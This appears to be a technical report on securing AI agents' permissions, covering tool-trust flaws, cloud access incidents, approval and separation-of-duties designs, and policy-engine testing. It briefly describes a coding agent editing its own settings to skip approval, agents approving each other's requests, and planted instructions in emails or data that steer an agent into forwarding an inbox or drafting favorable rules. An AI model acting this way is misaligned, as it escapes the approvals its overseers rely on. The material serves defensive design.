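Cursor, an AI code editor, had a security flaw because it trusted MCP configurations by name. Check Point Research reported in 2025 that Cursor asked users to approve a configuration once and then kept trusting it after it changed. In a shared project, someone could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and later change which program it started on the colleague's computer. Cursor fixed this by asking for approval again after any change to the configuration. A saved hash of the entry would be enough to detect such an edit, since the edit was made entirely in the configuration file.

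### Changed code behind the same definition

The change to the email tool postmark-mcp was harder to catch because it added no new tool or argument for a check on definitions to detect. The tool was a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that the package's publisher had released 15 ordinary versions and then one that secretly sent a copy of every message to an outside address. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

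Pinning the package itself would have helped. If a team installs a fixed version and verifies a hash of its files, the code on its own computer stays the same until somebody chooses to upgrade. The team can then review the code at each upgrade, though this takes far more work than reading a tool definition. Kraishan recommends that clients pin both package hashes and the hosts of remote servers, and warn the user if either changes. But the client never receives a remote server's code, so it cannot hash that code, and the vendor can change it at any time.

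A tool's behavior can change while its version number stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses without a version change, three of them after a reinstallation. The changes were not necessarily harmful, and the test does not measure whether they widened anyone's authority.

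Their program uses such test inputs to check whether a tool is still the one that was approved. When somebody approves a tool, the program records the tool's responses to a set of inputs. Later it sends a secret random selection of these inputs again and compares the answers. In an experiment where the researchers secretly replaced an agent's tools, this reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 of 16 to 9. It failed completely for two replacements that behaved differently only on inputs outside the test set. Test calls also have side effects if the tool does more than read data, so a team can't safely test a refund tool this way without a test account.

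The method would probably not have exposed postmark-mcp. Chen and colleagues note that the method can't detect a tool that leaks data while returning the expected response, and an email tool can return "sent" whether one person or two received the message.

Another approach is to limit what changed code can do. Ameur and colleagues mention AgentBound, a system that confines each server to the permissions in a manifest, much as a phone confines an app. A catalog server confined to the product database could not upload customers' files after an update, even if nobody noticed the new code. Confinement works less well when the harmful action uses the same route as the legitimate one. The email tool needed access to Postmark to send legitimate messages, and it sent the extra copies through Postmark too. A rule at the mail service limiting recipients could have stopped them, because it would apply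 to the message actually sent and not to the agent's request.

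## Cloud incidents in which access was wider than intended

In the four cloud incidents below, a program or a stranger had access that nobody needed them to have, unlike the altered email tool, which misused access it needed for its ordinary work. None of the four involves an AI agent, but agents run under the same kinds of roles, groups and access links. Real administrators made these mistakes during ordinary work, unlike the seeded edits used in experiments.

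Write Intended for the set of requests that the people responsible meant to allow. The excess access under a policy P is then

```
Excess(P) = Allow(P) − Intended
```

Comparing versions shows only how Allow(P) has grown, so it can catch excess access only when an edit adds it. The first version may already allow too much, or a term in the rule may cover more than its author thought.

| Cause of the excess | Cases | What comparing versions would show |
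|---|---|---|
| An edit widened the policy | AWS's support role (2021) | The added permission |
| Access was too broad from the start | Capital One (2019), Microsoft's download link (2020–2023) | Nothing, as long as later edits leave the excess alone |
| Administrators misunderstood a term in the rule | Google's Kubernetes service (2024) | A new permission for a group that looks harmless |

Hardly any company has a complete list of the requests it intends to allow, so other checks need a substitute. A reference policy sets a written upper limit on access, but it misses any excess that its author didn't think to exclude. An analysis of unused access uses logs to find every permission that nobody has used for, say, 90 days. It doesn't require anyone to foresee the excess, but it also reports permissions that people need only once a year.

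### One action added to a support policy

Every AWS customer's account contains a role that AWS's support systems use to gather administrative information. AWS writes the role's policy, and Check Point's *Leave It to The Machine* notes that customers cannot detach, modify or delete it. On December 21, 2021, at 23:48 UTC, AWS published a version of the policy that included `s3:GetObject`, the action that reads stored files. It withdrew the permission 8 hours and 35 minutes later.

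AWS publishes these policies, so outsiders can compare versions. JupiterOne's *Understanding Suspicious Updates to AWS Managed Policies* describes how its security team noticed the change on December 22, while security teams were busy with a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. In a five-sentence notice, AWS (2021) called the addition inadvertent. AWS did not explain how the action got into the policy, who had approved it or who first noticed the mistake.

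This change was a widening, and a request by the support role to read a customer's file is an obvious witness. But AWS wrote that the permission could not be used, because only a few tightly controlled systems can take on the role and those systems have no function for reading stored files. If so, the role's permissions grew while its authority stayed the same. Customers had to rely on AWS's account of its internal systems, although those who kept logs of file access could look for reads they didn't recognize.

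A comparison of the two versions would have returned "more permissive", but that result is probably routine for this policy, because AWS keeps extending it so that support staff can diagnose problems with more services. AWS was still updating the policy in December 2025, according to its change log, and one entry covers at least a dozen services, including the file store. A reviewer who sees "more permissive" at nearly every update has to spot the one new action that reads customers' data among many that read only settings.

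Checking updates against a reference policy would make that distinction automatically. If the policy bars the support role from ever reading the contents of customers' files, routine updates pass and this one fails. AWS seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it announced extra safeguards to stop the support policy from granting access to data.

### A firewall that could read credit card applications

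In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied credit card applications from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. An FBI agent, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, reconstructed the theft with the help of a file posted on GitHub, which contained three commands:

1. The first passed through a misconfigured firewall to one of the bank's servers and obtained credentials for a role with "WAF" in its name, short for web application firewall.
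2. The second used that role to list the bank's storage folders, of which there were more than 700.
3. The third copied the data from those folders that the role was allowed to read.

The faulty firewall explains only the first step. The other two worked because the role could list and read folders full of customers' data.

Thompson listed and copied folders on March 22. Capital One found out 117 days later, on July 17, when a stranger wrote to its address for security reports to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub. The data came from tens of millions of applications and included about 120,000 Social Security numbers. Court papers do not establish how long the role had been able to read the data. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) puts the discovery four months after the "initial misconfiguration", but the complaint gives a date only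 for the intrusion, and the excess access must have existed before then.

If the role was too broad from its first version, comparing later versions would not have revealed the excess access. An analysis of unused access would have been more likely to reveal it. According to Capital One, the role did not list folders in the ordinary course of business, so an analysis in early March 2019 should have reported the permission to list folders as unused. If that permission had been removed, the second command would have failed, and Thompson could have copied only folders whose names she already knew or could guess.

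The permission to read files is harder to judge from the logs. Martini mentions one stolen file that the role opened only once between January 1 and July 20, 2019, during the theft. But if the firewall had also regularly read a settings file of its own, an analysis based only on types of action would have counted "read a file" as used and left the permission in place for every folder. Finding the excess would have required checking each folder separately.

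The analysis would also have had to run before the intrusion. From March 22 on, the logs contained Thompson's requests, so an analysis in April would have counted "list folders" as a permission in use. A team that trims permissions this way therefore has to check whether the logged requests were legitimate. A role that suddenly starts listing folders should also trigger an alarm.

Paige Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations, including Capital One, and data from at least 30 (*United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson*, Forrest and Sung, 2025). According to the appeals court's majority opinion, she copied data if the credentials permitted it. Narrow permissions may therefore have protected some of the organizations whose data she did not take, although the opinion does not give the reason in each case. She also used stolen credentials to start servers and mine cryptocurrency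 at the customers' expense, which was possible only where a role had permission to create servers.

The firewall's own software never used its permission to list folders, so the extra permission did no harm until an intruder got in. An agent may well use such a permission without an intruder, if it is looking for a way to finish a task and finds that it can list 700 folders.

### A download link that gave away a whole storage account

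In July 2020, an AI research team at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub with a link for downloading them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that gives anyone with the link the access specified in it. The token allowed far more than downloading the models, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* by Wiz, the security company that found the problem.

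| Setting | What sharing the models required | What the token allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The models | The entire storage account, with 38 terabytes of private data |
| Actions | Reading | Reading, overwriting and deleting |
| Expiry | When the team stops offering the models | October 5, 2021, later changed to October 6, 2051 |

The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. A stranger could also have replaced the models with files that ran malicious code on the computers of people who downloaded them. Wiz reported the token on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later, almost three years after the team published it.

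Someone did edit the access once during that time. The day after the token's first expiry date, its expiry moved to 2051. In the notation used for policies, the change was

```
old:  any file ∧ any action ∧ date ≤ October 5, 2021
new:  any file ∧ any action ∧ date ≤ October 6, 2051
```

A comparison of the two versions would correctly report "more permissive", and any request after the first expiry date would be a witness, an example of access that only the new version allows. One witness is a student downloading a model in November 2021. The team wanted to allow such downloads, so an approver who saw this example would have no reason to object. The real problem was that both versions allowed any action on any file. A check against a reference policy that limits public links to reading files in the models folder would have rejected the token in July 2020.

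Any such check must first find the token. People generate these tokens on their own computers, and Wiz points out that Azure keeps no record of them, so the storage account still looks private to an administrator who inspects it. To track which tokens people use, the administrator has to turn on logging for each account and pay for it. An analysis of unused access would therefore have had little data to examine.

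Microsoft searched its public code for tokens like this one. Microsoft (2023) wrote that its scanner had detected this link, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. It didn't explain whether a person or a program had dismissed the finding, but it says it has fixed the cause. GitHub runs a second scanner with a detection rule from Microsoft. That rule covered links to particularly sensitive content, and Microsoft has since extended it to any token that has excessive privileges or lasts too long.

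Microsoft also recommends that tokens expire within an hour, but a link on a public download page has to last longer. Wiz's suggestion of a separate storage account for public files fits this case better. A token with the same careless settings would then have exposed only public files, though strangers could still have tampered with the models.

### A group with more members than administrators thought

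Kubernetes is software for running programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. An administrator gives people access by binding a role, such as one that allows reading stored passwords, to a user or a group. The built-in group `system:authenticated` contains everyone who has logged in successfully. In Amazon's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services, those are users in the customer's own identity system. In Google's service, anyone with a Google account can log in, including people with no connection to the customer.

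Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, reported in January 2024 that some administrators had bound powerful roles to this group, probably because they believed it contained only their own users. An outsider needed no special skill to exploit the mistake. Google has a public web page where developers can get a login token for testing, and a cluster that accepts the token will also return, on request, a list of the actions its holder may perform. In Orca's demonstration, that list included reading every secret in the cluster.

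Comparing versions could have flagged the moment when an administrator added such a binding, but the result might not have helped:

```
more permissive: members of system:authenticated may now read secrets
```

A reviewer who shares the administrator's belief will read this as "our users may now read secrets" and approve it. The problem is obvious if the witness is a particular person, such as a stranger with a Gmail address. A solver can return that witness only if its model of the group includes strangers. If whoever built the model also thought the group meant employees, the solver will prove that no outsider can get in.

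Orca considers the mistake especially likely when companies move clusters they ran themselves to Google. If a company copies its rules across unchanged, a comparison of the old and new rules returns "equivalent", but the group that used to contain the company's staff now contains anybody with a Google account. Lee and Lee's relabeled fields had the same effect, because the rule stayed the same while the set it referred to changed.

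A fixed prohibition works better here because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system:authenticated group. Tenable's *4.1.10 Avoid non-default bindings to system:authenticated* tells administrators to find every binding to the group that they or their colleagues have added, and to replace unsafe ones with bindings to groups they define themselves. An analysis of unused access might well miss the problem, since employees may use an unsafe binding every day.

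Google built a narrower prohibition into its product. Starting with version 1.28, the service blocks binding this group to the cluster administrator role, but administrators can still bind it to other roles, including one that allows reading secrets. Google also began notifying customers whose clusters might be vulnerable.

It is hard to tell how long any cluster was open or whether strangers got in. A cluster's log records an outside visitor as a 21-digit number that only Google can match to an account. Orca knew of no large attack that had exploited the mistake.

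### How often it happens

Google's is the only one of the four cases with a reliable total against which to compare the number of affected systems. Orca wrote a short program that scanned a known range of internet addresses for a week, found about 250,000 active clusters and checked which had extra roles bound to the group.

| Result | Clusters | Share of those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Active clusters scanned | 250,000 | 100% |
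| Potentially vulnerable | 1,300 | 0.5% |
| Open to immediate takeover or large-scale theft of secrets | 108 | 0.04% |

The serious form of the mistake was therefore rare, at about one cluster in 2,300. The 1,300 may include bindings that did little harm, since Orca counted them as "potentially" vulnerable and many gave only read access. The Stack reports that a Google security bulletin confirmed the 1,300 figure.

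Orca estimated that it had scanned only 2% of all the clusters in Google's service. If the rest were similar, about 65,000 would be potentially vulnerable and more than 5,000 wide open. But Orca scanned an address range rather than a random sample, and the clusters in it may differ from the rest in age or kind of customer, so those totals are little better than guesses. TechRadar's *A Google Kubernetes security flaw could let anyone with a Gmail account* reported that a quarter of a million clusters could be vulnerable, but that is the number Orca scanned, nearly 200 times the number it flagged.

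Even the correct rate covers one mistake in one product, and only where an outsider can detect it. It doesn't cover roles like Capital One's, whose excess permissions were invisible until somebody obtained the credentials. Thompson scanned millions of addresses and obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations, but those numbers don't give a rate for companies or roles either, because a large company can have thousands of addresses.

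The earlier finding by Xu, Naing and colleagues, that 38.1% of the access-denied cases they studied ended in a security misconfiguration, is not directly comparable with Orca's 0.5%. It measures how often a particular kind of edit went wrong, whereas Orca measured the share of running systems that contained one particular error on the day of the scan. A team that wants to know how much excess access its agents have would learn more by comparing the agents' roles with their logs than by relying on either percentage.

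### Which cases become public, and who explains them

In each of the four cases, outsiders could see part of the problem without any help from the company concerned.

| Case | What outsiders could see | Outsider known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's support role | The text of the policy | JupiterOne |
| Capital One | A file about the theft on GitHub | A stranger who sent an email |
| Microsoft's link | The link on GitHub | Wiz |
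| Google's clusters | Their internet addresses | Orca |

An agent's role inside a company usually offers outsiders nothing of the kind, and insiders rarely complain about having too much access, so the problem can stay hidden until data leaks. The seven incidents from 2016 to 2019 that Shen lists fit this pattern, since all of them are leaks or exposures of data. The smallest involved 42,000 patients. A role that has had too much access for years without anyone abusing it would not appear on such a list.

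Official statements can undercount too. In August 2019, AWS's security chief told Senator Ron Wyden that the company knew of no other "noteworthy" compromises of customers through the technique used at Capital One. He also conceded, according to Banking Dive, that AWS might not have heard about small numbers of cases. The appeals court later counted at least 200 organizations whose credentials Thompson had obtained. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since "noteworthy" is vague and the court did not describe how she attacked each victim. Still, someone who counted only famous incidents would record the Capital One theft and miss the rest.

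The causes in these reports mostly come from people with something to lose or to sell. For Capital One, there are at least three versions:

- AWS blamed the bank. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes its letter to Wyden, according to which a misconfigured firewall let the attacker in and permissions that were "likely broader than intended" made matters worse.
- Senators Wyden and Elizabeth Warren blamed AWS. They argued that Google had protected its customers since 2013, and Microsoft since 2017, against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on her behalf. In Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. AWS called their letter baseless.
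- The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), blamed management and audit. OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) imposed an $80 million penalty for failings that began around 2015, when the bank prepared to move to the cloud without an effective assessment of the risks. Its internal auditors then missed numerous weaknesses, and it did not deal effectively with alerts.

All three accounts could be right, because the theft required a way in, a credential to steal and a role that could read the data. AWS's account implies that customers should check their roles, while the senators' implies that the provider should change its product. The regulator's order is the most official of the three, but it is the least useful for choosing a check on permissions because its findings do not mention the firewall's role. The bank accepted the penalty without admitting or denying the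 findings.

The evidence that the role was broader than intended is weak for such a famous case. AWS said only that it "likely" was, and had a commercial reason to say so. The complaint supports the claim independently, because Capital One's logs showed that the role did not normally list folders. Classifying the case as "too broad from the start" is a further inference, because someone may have widened the role in a later edit, which comparing versions would have caught.

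Microsoft and Wiz agree on the dates and the type of token but chose to mention different things. Microsoft stressed that no customer data was exposed and that the token feature itself had no flaw. It left out that strangers could have overwritten the models. Wiz described that danger at length, criticized the feature as very hard to monitor, and explained how its own product can find such tokens. Google and Orca disagreed in much the same way about the Kubernetes group. Google regards the group's membership as intended behavior. Orca accepts that customers are responsible for their own permissions but thinks Google may need to do more about a group that is so widely misunderstood.

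## Who may publish a change to the rules

Companies increasingly let AI agents draft policies, label data and propose new tools, so an agent may be writing rules that it has to obey. None of the four cloud incidents involved this problem, but in 2025 a security researcher showed that a coding agent could edit its own settings so that it no longer had to ask for approval.

Lee and Lee call this the authorship hazard. It can arise even when one agent drafts the policy and another has to obey it. In their setting, the drafting agent belongs to the company that owns the data, and the policy restricts the agents of a company that wants to use the data. If the second company can plant text in the data the drafting agent reads, it can instruct that agent to draft a policy in its favor.

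They also inspected four systems that use language models to generate policies or the data models that policies refer to. The developers measured the quality of the drafts, but none of the systems had a step where a person or program decides whether a draft may take effect.

### Drafting without publishing

Lee and Lee's principle is that an agent may draft rules but must never publish them. Even a malicious draft has no effect until the policy engine starts to enforce it, so publication is the step to protect. They prove that an agent cannot increase its own rights under four conditions:

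1. The agent has no way to call the publishing function.
2. The publishing function requires an approval from a separate approval service.
3. No sequence of the agent's actions can produce such an approval.
4. When two companies agree on access to data, the agreement contains the policy the owner has published, whatever text the other side's agent sent.

Only publication can change the published policies and labels. The agent can neither publish nor obtain the approval that publication requires, so no sequence of its actions can change them. Every right the agent holds was therefore in the published policies and labels when the agent received it. Harrison and colleagues' undecidability result depends on commands that change the table of permissions, and the agent has no such command.

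Lee and Lee tested the fourth condition in 12 negotiations on real data-sharing software. When they asked for a wider permission than the owner had published, the software returned an agreement containing the published policy. But when a request quoted an old offer, the software returned a wider policy that the owner had since published. The other three conditions depend on how a company builds its system, and no one has tried to break them in an experiment.

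The proof also doesn't cover persuasion, and Lee and Lee warn that it addresses only the smaller part of the problem. An agent that cannot publish can still write a misleading draft and wait for a busy person to approve it. Most of Lee and Lee's 90 edits would have changed access or weakened a duty if someone had approved them.

### What an approval has to cover

In Lee and Lee's design, an approval contains a hash of the exact draft, works once and soon expires. The approval service, which no agent can reach, logs who gave each approval. If the retailer's finance manager approves a $600 refund limit and an agent then changes the draft to $6,000, the hash no longer matches and publication fails.

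Making each approval work only once prevents an agent from reusing it, which a hash alone would not do. Suppose the manager approves the $600 limit for December and restores the $500 limit in January. In February, an agent could resubmit the December draft with the old approval, and the hash would still match.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a similar control for files that an agent wants to run and found both protections necessary. The first version checked only the description of the approved action, so an agent could swap the file after approval and run something else. A later version let agents reuse approvals and blocked only 77.8% of such attempts in tests. Single-use approvals raised this to 100%. The program that runs the file also marks the approval as used, so a failure in a later step cannot make the approval valid again.

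Reusable approvals make sense for some other purposes. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running agents in which a person approves the hash of a build script, and agents may run the script repeatedly until somebody edits it. Running the same script twice is usually harmless, but publishing an old policy again undoes every change made since.

A matching hash shows that the text is the same, but not that the approver understood it. Lee and Lee note that the text a person sees on screen can differ from what a program reads. If somebody relabels a data field between approval and publication, the policy may allow more even though its hash stays the same. An approval should therefore also identify the labels and the tool list that the approver saw, and the service should reject the approval if either has changed.

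### Separating duties

Separation of duties means that nobody can both propose and approve a sensitive action. Accountants have long used it to prevent fraud, since stealing then takes two people. It is harder to apply to agents. According to an industry analysis Jing quotes, people cannot approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other." If a drafting agent can ask a second agent for approval, and both follow the same planted instruction, the second agent's approval is not an independent check.

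Lee and Lee require a person to approve every draft and two people to approve the riskier ones.

| Change | Approval in Lee and Lee's design |
|---|---|
| Policy edit that the text classifier does not flag | A person |
| Policy edit that it flags, including a looser upper limit | Two people |
| First policy for a set of data | Two people, with a person assigning or confirming every label |
| New label on a data field | Two people |
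| Change to the central registry of labels, or to the classifier itself | Two people |

An agent may propose a label but cannot put it into effect. Changes to the registry and the classifier count as the most powerful because they affect how the system treats later edits. Someone who could edit the classifier alone could stop it from flagging label changes, then relabel the consignee through ordinary review.

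The reference policy needs the same protection. In Lee and Lee's design, the data's owner sets the upper limit for another company's sub-agents, and that company can't raise it. At the retailer, the developers who maintain the refund agent should not control the $600 reference limit. Otherwise, they could raise it to $5,000 in one pull request and the agent's own limit in the next, and the second change would pass the check against the reference policy. Jing keeps the policy file where the agent cannot write to it and stores a hash of it separately so that any later change can be detected.

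A second approver helps only if they catch bad edits that the first one misses. If each independently missed one bad edit in five, both would miss one in 25. In practice they read the same draft and may fall for the same misleading label, so the benefit is probably smaller. Lee and Lee did not measure how many bad edits approvers catch. The best-known attempt to measure this for software tested maintainers without their consent, and the paper was withdrawn.

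### Limits on what anyone can grant

Some systems also restrict what a person or agent can grant, no matter who approves it. In Kubernetes, a cluster management system, users can create, edit or assign a role only if they already hold every permission in it. An administrator can exempt a user by granting a special permission, called "escalate" for creating or editing roles and "bind" for assigning them.

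Someone who cannot read stored passwords therefore cannot write a role that grants access to them. This restriction removes many of the arrows in an escalation graph, but it doesn't prevent agents from gaining authority. A user who may read the passwords can still give that permission to a hundred agents that lacked it.

AWS uses permissions boundaries, which set the most that a role's own policies can give it:

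```
access from the role's policies  =  Allow(role's policies) ∩ Allow(boundary)
```

Suppose the boundary allows reading only the photo bucket. If a developer attaches a policy that allows reading every bucket, the role can still read only the photos. A central team can let developers create roles on condition that each new role carries the boundary.

A permissions boundary applies to every request, so it still works when an administrator edits a policy in the console and skips the pipeline's checks. It fails if the developers can edit or remove it. The alerts that AWS recommends for changes to agents' permissions also cover changes to boundaries.

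Eisenach and colleagues apply a similar limit to agents that start helper agents. A helper's permissions must lie within those of the agent that starts it, and the system refuses a wider request rather than reducing it to fit. They proved in Lean that no agent can grant permissions to itself. They also proved a limit for the whole tree of helpers, but it covers only grants that agents make, so a person can still give a helper more permissions than the agent above it has.

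### Policies that a model changes during a task

Waiting for a person to approve changes is practical when policies change weekly, but not when they change at every step of a task. Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, starts with a policy that comes from the user's request, and a model proposes changes to it while the agent works. In their main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

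| What the agent has learned | Proposed change to its policy | How Progent treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The list asks for a summary of recent email, posted to the user's Slack chat account | Add reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow posts only to "alice" | Applies automatically |
| An email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Add sending email, if the instruction fools the model | Needs approval |

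An update that adds any allowed call needs approval, even if it also removes ten others. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

Progent splits each policy update into two steps to make manipulation harder. First, a model decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the tool's reply. A model reads the reply and writes the new policy only if the first step finds that a change may be needed. An attacker's text in the reply can still influence the second step, which is why the solver's check matters.

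The protection also depends on who answers the requests for approval. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases with no defense and 2.5% with the initial policy alone. With updates turned on, the rate was 1.0% when the system approved every expansion automatically, slightly lower when it denied every expansion, and zero when a person reviewed them. Shi and colleagues assumed that this person had strong security awareness and would, for example, reject a malicious recipient, so the zero rate may not hold for a tired user.

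Companies can also add fixed policies that the model can't change. Shi and colleagues state that the agent can then make only the calls that the fixed policy allows, but their algorithm guarantees less, because the model's policy applies whenever no rule in the fixed policy matches a call. Only explicit prohibitions in the fixed policy limit what the model's policy can allow, so a company has to list what it wants to rule out.

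### How many approvers a network needs

Requiring approval also creates a staffing problem. Lee and Lee's setting is a network of companies that share trade data, with a central group of approvers. In each period, N companies submit λ drafts each. A share π are first policies for new data, which always need the stricter review, and the classifier sends a share e of the rest there too. If K approvers can each handle C reviews, they keep up as long as

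```
Nλ[π + (1 − π)e] ≤ KC
```

Take 500 companies with 0.2 drafts each, 5% of them first policies and 71% of the rest escalated, and three approvers who can each handle 20 reviews:

```
arriving:  500 × 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.71) ≈ 72 reviews
capacity:  3 × 20 = 60 reviews
```

The backlog grows by about 12 reviews per period, so about 120 drafts are waiting after ten periods. A fourth approver would stop this growth, provided each draft takes one review. If two approvers read each draft and both readings count toward their limits of 20, demand doubles to about 145 reviews and the network needs eight approvers. Lee and Lee simulated 1,008 scenarios, and the results matched the inequality.

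The 71% comes from an artificial set of 380 drafts, most of them attacks, so it probably overstates the normal workload. The mix of drafts makes a large difference, even for the same 500 companies.

| Situation | First policies | Share of the rest escalated | Reviews per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee's set of drafts | 5% | 71% | 72 |
| The same drafts, without special review of label changes | 5% | 37% | 40 |
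| Nine drafts in ten are harmless, and a tenth of those change a label | 5% | 17% | 21 |
| All drafts cover new data | 100% | none left | 100 |

Three approvers can handle the two middle cases. In the first case, reviewing label changes overloads them, but dropping that review would reopen the gap that the relabeled fields exposed. In the last case, which could occur when many companies join at once, every draft needs the stricter review, so the classifier makes no difference.

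An attacker could also flood the queue with harmless drafts to stall everyone else's. Lee and Lee limit how many drafts each company may submit. In a simulated flood without the limit, approvers handled 3,340 drafts from other companies and 3,860 from the attacker. With the limit, they handled 7,116 from other companies and 84 from the attacker.

Another option is federated review, in which each company reviews its own drafts and the central group handles only changes to labels, the registry and the classifier. If a share μ of all drafts contain such changes, the central group keeps up as long as Nλμ ≤ KC. In the set of 380 drafts, μ was 34%, so the 500 companies would send the central group 34 reviews instead of 72, and three approvers would be enough.

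The gain from federation depends on how often labels change, which Lee and Lee did not measure on a real network. At 0.6 drafts per company, three central approvers could support 5,000 companies if μ, the share of drafts that change labels, were 2%, but only 292 if it were 34%. Without federation, they could support 100 to 250. Local reviewers know their own data better, and Lee and Lee argue that each company is already responsible for it. But at a small exporter, the person who asks the agent for a draft may be the only one available to approve it, so requesting and approving would no longer be separate duties.

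### Whether a proven edit needs a person

The workload would fall much further if edits could go live without a person's approval whenever a solver proves that they add no access, which AWS's pipeline tools make possible. Eisenach and colleagues argue more generally that computing grows but human attention does not, so people should focus on cases where software cannot recover from a mistake.

Eisenach and colleagues' system lets an agent write a new tool and start using it without asking anyone. The tool has to declare what kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages. The system rejects the tool if its code uses any undeclared access, and offers it to the agent only if the agent's own permissions cover everything declared. The agent can then work faster, but it cannot reach anything new. Eisenach and colleagues have proved properties of individual checks, but not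 that the checks together would contain a malicious program.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested policies written with and without human review. As in AutoCedar, a model drafts rules and revises them until a solver finds no violations, but in ActGov the solver checks the rules against fixed safety requirements. In the main experiment, administrators also reviewed the finished rules. The table shows one agent model's results on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks with planted instructions.

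| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Ten rounds of revision, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Five rounds, without human review | 53.3% | 0.7% |

Leaving out the reviewers did not make attacks more successful. But the policies without review were also written by a different model, from half as much training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of review. With two other models as policy writers, successful attacks remained just as rare, but agents completed only about 30% of tasks. The unreviewed policies mostly failed by being too strict.

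Lee and Lee are more cautious and send even unflagged drafts to a person. They point out that in ActGov's automatic version, the same model writes the policy and is bound by it, and that its training material includes attackers' text. The fixed safety requirements limit the damage only from dangers that somebody thought to include.

An edit can also do harm without adding access. If it removes a monitoring program's permission to read logs, the company may no longer notice an attack. If it prohibits refunds by mistake, the retailer's agent would stop working until someone repaired the rule. Both edits would pass a check that looks only for added access.

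Automatic publication is reasonable for many edits, because a tired reviewer is unlikely to find new access that a solver has ruled out. It is suitable only if the comparison between versions covers duties, labels and the tool list as well as the rules, and the team can quickly restore the previous version. A person should review first policies, which have no earlier version to compare with, and any edit for which the solver returns "unknown". A person should also review edits to monitoring programs' permissions, even when they only remove access.

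### What official standards require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a catalog of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies have to follow it, and many companies choose to. It predates today's AI agents, but several of its controls apply directly to changes in their permissions.

| Control | What it requires | For an agent's permissions |
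|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that need separation and assign access accordingly | The drafting agent can't publish |
| CM-3, change control | Review proposed changes, approve or reject them in light of their security impact, and keep records | An approval step before publication |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyze a change's effect on security before making it | A comparison of the old and new catalogs |
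| CM-5, restrictions on changes | Limit who can make changes | Only the publishing service can write to the policy store |
| AU-9, protection of logs | Prevent unauthorized changes to audit records | Agents can't alter the record of approvals |

None of these controls requires a solver or a hash. CM-3 also lets each organization decide which types of change its process covers. A company that lists policy files but omits data labels could follow its process and still let someone relabel the consignee without review.

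NIST's newer work on agents has not yet produced requirements. In February 2026, it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about how organizations should identify and control agents, and it outlines a proposed project, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and promises to release material gradually instead of setting a fixed comment period.

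## Faults and unseen changes in the systems that enforce and check the rules

After a company approves and publishes a policy, a program still has to apply it. If that program has a bug, or a server still uses last month's policy, an agent may be able to make requests that the approved policy forbids. Even if a solver has correctly proved that an edit adds no access, the proof applies only to the formulas it checked and does not rule out extra access in the running system.

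### How Cedar's developers test the engine

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the two versions of Cedar that its developers maintain, a model in the proof language Lean and a production version in the programming language Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the production version has 15,693, partly because the model has no parser to read policy text. The team proved, for example, that in the model a matching forbid rule always leads to a refusal and the order of the rules never affects the decision. The proofs do not cover the Rust code, which decides whether a real request goes through.

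To check that the two versions agree, the team uses differential random testing. A program generates policies, data and requests, gives them to both versions and reports every disagreement. It runs for six hours a day on each test target, usually trying millions of inputs. Purely random inputs would mostly test the error messages, because a random policy tends to mention users and attributes that don't exist. So the generator creates a schema first, then data that fit it, then policies and requests about those data. For parts without a model, such as the parser, the team tests general properties instead. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy.

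| Method | Part examined | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | Validator, which checks policies against the schema | 4 |
| Random comparison with the model | Decisions on requests | 6 |
| Random comparison with the model | Validator | 4 |
| Random tests of general properties | Parser and formatter | 8 |
| Random tests of general properties | Validator | 3 |

The proofs and the tests found different kinds of faults. While proving that the validator always finishes, the team discovered inputs on which it never would. Random testing had missed this fault because such inputs are extremely rare. Random comparisons of the Rust version with the model were good at finding small differences in interpretation. The Rust version accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not, which could matter to a rule that admits only the office network. In another case the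 model wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an address, so a disagreement does not by itself show which version to fix.

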